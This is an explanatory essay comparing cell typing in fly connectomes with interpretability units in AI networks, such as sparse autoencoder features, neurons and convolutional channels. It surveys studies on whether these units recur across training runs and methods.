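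These checks matter because nothing in the training directly rewards true descriptions. The first copy could write a false description that still helps the second reconstruct the activations. A reader would find it harder to spot the problem with a false but fluent sentence than with a feature that responds to obviously unrelated passages.

The tool also describes all the activations at a token together, so its users don't have to choose between neurons, features and clusters. This is convenient for checking whether a model has recognised a test, but finding out which weights produced that recognition, or what would happen if they changed, still requires smaller units.

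## Do the units found in AI networks recur across models and methods?

Schlegel and colleagues could not find about a third of the hemibrain's cell types in a second fly. AI researchers can run a similar test by training a second network from a different random start and looking for the same units, which is like mapping a second fly. They can also rerun the method that finds the units on the same network, which is like asking a second team to sort the same brain into types. The second test should give closer agreement, because the network has not changed.

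### Training the same autoencoder twice

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activity using a few features from a large dictionary, and its training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the starting weights affect which features it learns. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order each time and varied only the starting weights.

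Each dictionary lists its features in an arbitrary order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match them. A feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. An algorithm paired every feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). It did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. That allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, so the rule is not especially strict.

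Only 42% of the features were shared between runs. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared. Adding more runs increased the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

The unmatched features were harder to describe on average, but many had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a single run probably misses some features that people would want to know about.

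### Why later estimates are higher

Two studies used smaller dictionaries and found more agreement. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) trained three autoencoders at each of several settings on a very small Pythia model. Both studies compared only the decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7.

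| Study | Features in the dictionary | What counts as recurring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Same partner by both directions in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Same partner by both directions in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | A match in at least 95% of the other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia 70M | 8,192 | A match in both other runs | 64% |

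The models and matching rules differ, but the pattern fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlapped less within Pythia 160M. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, the share of recurring features also varied with the number allowed to be active at once. It was 64% with 64 active features, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256, where most features had almost stopped firing.

Lim and colleagues found that features matched by direction also usually activate on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 at the two lower settings. A match in direction would mean little if the two features responded to different text. They also found that six measurements from a single run can be used to rank a recurring feature above a non-recurring one about 87% of the time. An analyst could use a score based on these measurements to flag doubtful features without doing more runs.

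The features that fail to recur also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed a sample of the most stable features from an autoencoder, and separately removed four times as many of the least stable ones. Removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Many of the unstable features respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

### Different directions in the same space

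Unstable features are not just noise, because together they cover much the same part of the network's activity in every run. For example, suppose one autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another might have

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

The highest similarity between a feature in the first set and one in the second is 2/3, just below the threshold, so none match. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and reproduced it with artificial data in which some of the true features lay in a shared low-dimensional space. They caution that it may not explain every unstable feature.

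Fly researchers had a similar problem with "daisy-chains" of cell types. Both brains contained the same range of neurons, but the boundaries one team had drawn within that range did not reappear in the other brain.

### Can better training solve the problem?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have been too pessimistic and should report consistency as a standard measure. They prove that two runs must find the same features if the reconstruction is perfect, the data are varied enough, and no two sparse combinations of features produce the same activity. On artificial data with 16 true features, a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of features active, came close to this ideal, with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features.

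On a real language model, the average similarity between runs was 0.80. This is encouraging, but it can't be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because an average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of features recurred. The artificial test also favoured the autoencoder by giving it exactly the right number of features. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders did much worse in a different artificial test.

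When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never recurred fell, then levelled off at about 8%. Autoencoders that penalise the total strength of the features, instead of fixing how many are active, had almost no such features. However, they reconstructed the activity less accurately with a similar number of active features.

A more promising remedy is to combine several runs, much as Schlegel and colleagues defined cell types from three hemispheres at once. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features most likely to recur. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed the activity almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder.

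Checking whether features recur can also catch errors that description scores miss. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 that had random weights and had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the autoencoders' features could still score well, but few of the features recurred.

### Splitting and combining features

Two dictionaries can also contain different features because an analyst chose different sizes. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define canonical units as a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further. To test whether autoencoders find such units, they compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

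If an added feature improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller dictionary missed. For instance, the dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768. If an added feature made the reconstruction worse, it mostly duplicated existing features and could replace one or more of them. Larger dictionaries contained features of both kinds, so the smaller ones were incomplete.

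Some of the replacements were narrower versions of a single feature. In an earlier study, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. This resembles the splitting of Tm5 neurons into six types.

Other replacements combined several features, which has no real equivalent in cell typing. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, because combining features lowers the penalty, as in the earlier example of cats and cars. When fly researchers split a type, each neuron still belongs to one type, and merging the new types restores the original. The nine combinations can be merged into three colours or three shapes, but no single merger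 gives both.

To see whether features in large dictionaries are combinations of simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, Germany and famous people. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the features' directions, so this breakdown may miss something in many features.

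In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that the disagreements between dictionaries are compatible with a fixed set of basic features. In their theory, a larger dictionary recovers more of this set, starting with the most common. They tested the theory on two embedding models, which convert text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method that doesn't look for sparse features, the overlap was at most 15%.

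Peng and colleagues also found that features lost to splitting can return. A feature for the prefix "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered in the largest ones. The drop in accuracy disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active features per text as the largest. Some splitting may therefore come from allowing too few active features.

This is good evidence that common features persist. But it covers only about 2,900 features (70% of 4,096), or about 2% of the largest dictionary, so it is little evidence about whether the rest would reappear in a second run.

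### Useful without being unique

A feature may not need to recur to be useful. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a list of the features the network truly uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

This reply is strong when the aim is to explain one behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues tested their account of how a model adds 36 and 59 by changing features and checking the model's answer. Their result would hold even if another transcoder had divided the calculation into different features.

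The reply is weaker when the aim is to list every feature in a model. Some researchers had hoped to make such a list and use it to check, for example, that the model will never lie. If each run misses some features, the absence of a feature for lying is poor evidence that the model can't lie. There is also a practical problem. Song and colleagues point out that people must interpret the features again after each run if they can't match them to the old ones.

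### Neurons in separately trained models

Neurons are part of the network itself, so testing whether they recur requires a second network. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through each model. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations had the highest correlation with its own.

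With thousands of candidates, a fairly high correlation can arise by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore took each neuron's best correlation, subtracted the best correlation obtained with random mixtures of neurons, and called the neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized model (about 1.3%) passed, compared with about 4.2% in a smaller model.

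The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, another responds to medical text, and a third makes the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training and found that over 80% remained universal at later stages. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

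A neuron can have a clear meaning in one model and no counterpart in another, so these percentages are compatible with the recent evidence that most neurons are readable. Tigges and colleagues, for example, studied a single model. Gurnee and colleagues' measure includes weak activations as well as strong ones. Tigges and colleagues found they could mostly ignore the weak ones, so a test based on strong activations might find more matches.

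Some neurons recur even in models with different designs. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) matched neurons across eight vision models that had learned different tasks, and found shared neurons for object outlines, object parts and colours. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples of neurons shared by language models from different families, such as Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5. These examples don't show what share of a network such neurons make up.

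### Clusters of neurons

No study appears to have partitioned the weight graphs of two separately trained networks and checked whether the same clusters appear in both. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* tests only whether each trained network divides more cleanly than shuffled copies of itself. Two networks could both pass this test and have completely different clusters. All the networks trained on pictures of clothing passed, compared with two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits and only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

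The closest test comes from *Seeing is Believing* (2023), which uses a training method that encourages modules to form. Small networks that learned the same arithmetic task from different random seeds formed different modules, and even slight noise in the starting weights strongly affected the final network. Some patterns recurred, though, including many copies of a small circuit in which three neurons connect to one neuron in the next layer.

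Modules can be much more predictable if training rewards them directly. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) divides a network's neurons into two groups in advance and rewards the groups for carrying different information. A community-detection algorithm then recovered the groups with an average agreement of 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.02 without the reward.

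A newer method looks for groups of neurons that recur across prompts instead of across networks. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used ten million prompts to find which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B most affected the next token. They built a graph linking neurons that were important on the same prompts unusually often, then ran a community-detection algorithm on it.

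One community consists of six neurons that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues kept these six and four neurons that are important on many kinds of prompt, and removed all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers. This hardly changed the model's predictions, whereas removing the six neurons instead changed them substantially. Across all the communities, the method could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

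This is much better causal evidence than that from earlier work on weight-graph clusters. But it comes from one model, and the communities depend on the data and resolution chosen. Someone would still have to find a similar group for "an" in a separately trained model.

### What flies share and networks do not

Flies have an advantage in this test because they inherit a developmental programme that produces cell types. Experience seems to add little in the optic lobe. Matsliah and colleagues cite experiments that raised flies in darkness and detected no changes in the neurons that carry visual signals to the central brain, and only subtle changes in visual behaviour.

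Separately trained networks share only their architecture, data and objective. Their weights start random, and nothing assigns a particular job to a particular neuron. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep their connections, the network behaves exactly as before. Different training runs may also find different solutions that work equally well.

If a common cell type has no counterpart in a second fly, the analyst has therefore probably drawn its boundaries badly. But a neuron with no counterpart in a second network may still be a real and important part of the first. This defence does not apply to Paulo and Belrose's result, because they used their autoencoders on the same network.

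A second difference, which helps explain that result, is that a feature has no physical boundary like a fly neuron's membrane. Two analysts who disagree about a neuron's type can still agree on where the cell ends. Reconstruction errors can misplace that boundary, but it still exists. A feature's direction depends on the size of the dictionary, the number of features that may be active and the autoencoder's random initialisation. Tests of whether features recur therefore test the decomposition method as well as the network.

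### Convolutional channels as cell types

Matsliah and colleagues compared the optic lobe to a convolutional network, in which the closest counterpart to a cell type is a channel. A channel is like a sheet of identical neurons that each apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at a different position in the image. In the first layer of the networks studied in *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), each of the 96 channels covers a 55 by 55 grid of positions and so contains 3,025 copies of one unit.

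A type such as Mi4 is arranged similarly, with one neuron in each column. Seung extends the comparison to the wiring, treating the average pattern of connections from Tm1 to Dm3 as a filter. The match is inexact because real neurons of one type vary, while the copies in a channel have identical weights by design.

We know from an artificial network's design which neurons belong to the same channel, but not whether that channel recurs in another network. Li and colleagues trained four networks on the same photographs from different random starting weights, and all four reached 58.7% to 58.8% accuracy. When the researchers matched channels by their activity, the best pairs in the first layer had correlations near 1 and the worst had correlations near 0.3. The networks shared a core set of channels, but each also had some that the others lacked.

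Li and colleagues suggest that networks sometimes divide the same job among different numbers of channels. For example, one network might represent faces with six channels and another with five, which would leave one channel without a match even though both networks represent much the same information.

The filters themselves recur more widely. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) reports the same basic spatial patterns in networks trained on different image sets, and even in networks trained with random labels. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) reports that a simplified image network restricted to eight fixed filters was almost as accurate as one that learned its own.

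Finding the same filter in different models does not show that they share a channel, though. A filter describes how a unit combines neighbouring positions, but what the unit responds to also depends on which earlier channels supply its input. Fly researchers would likewise struggle to tell what a neuron responds to if they knew only the shape of the area from which it collects input, and not which types of neuron provide that input.
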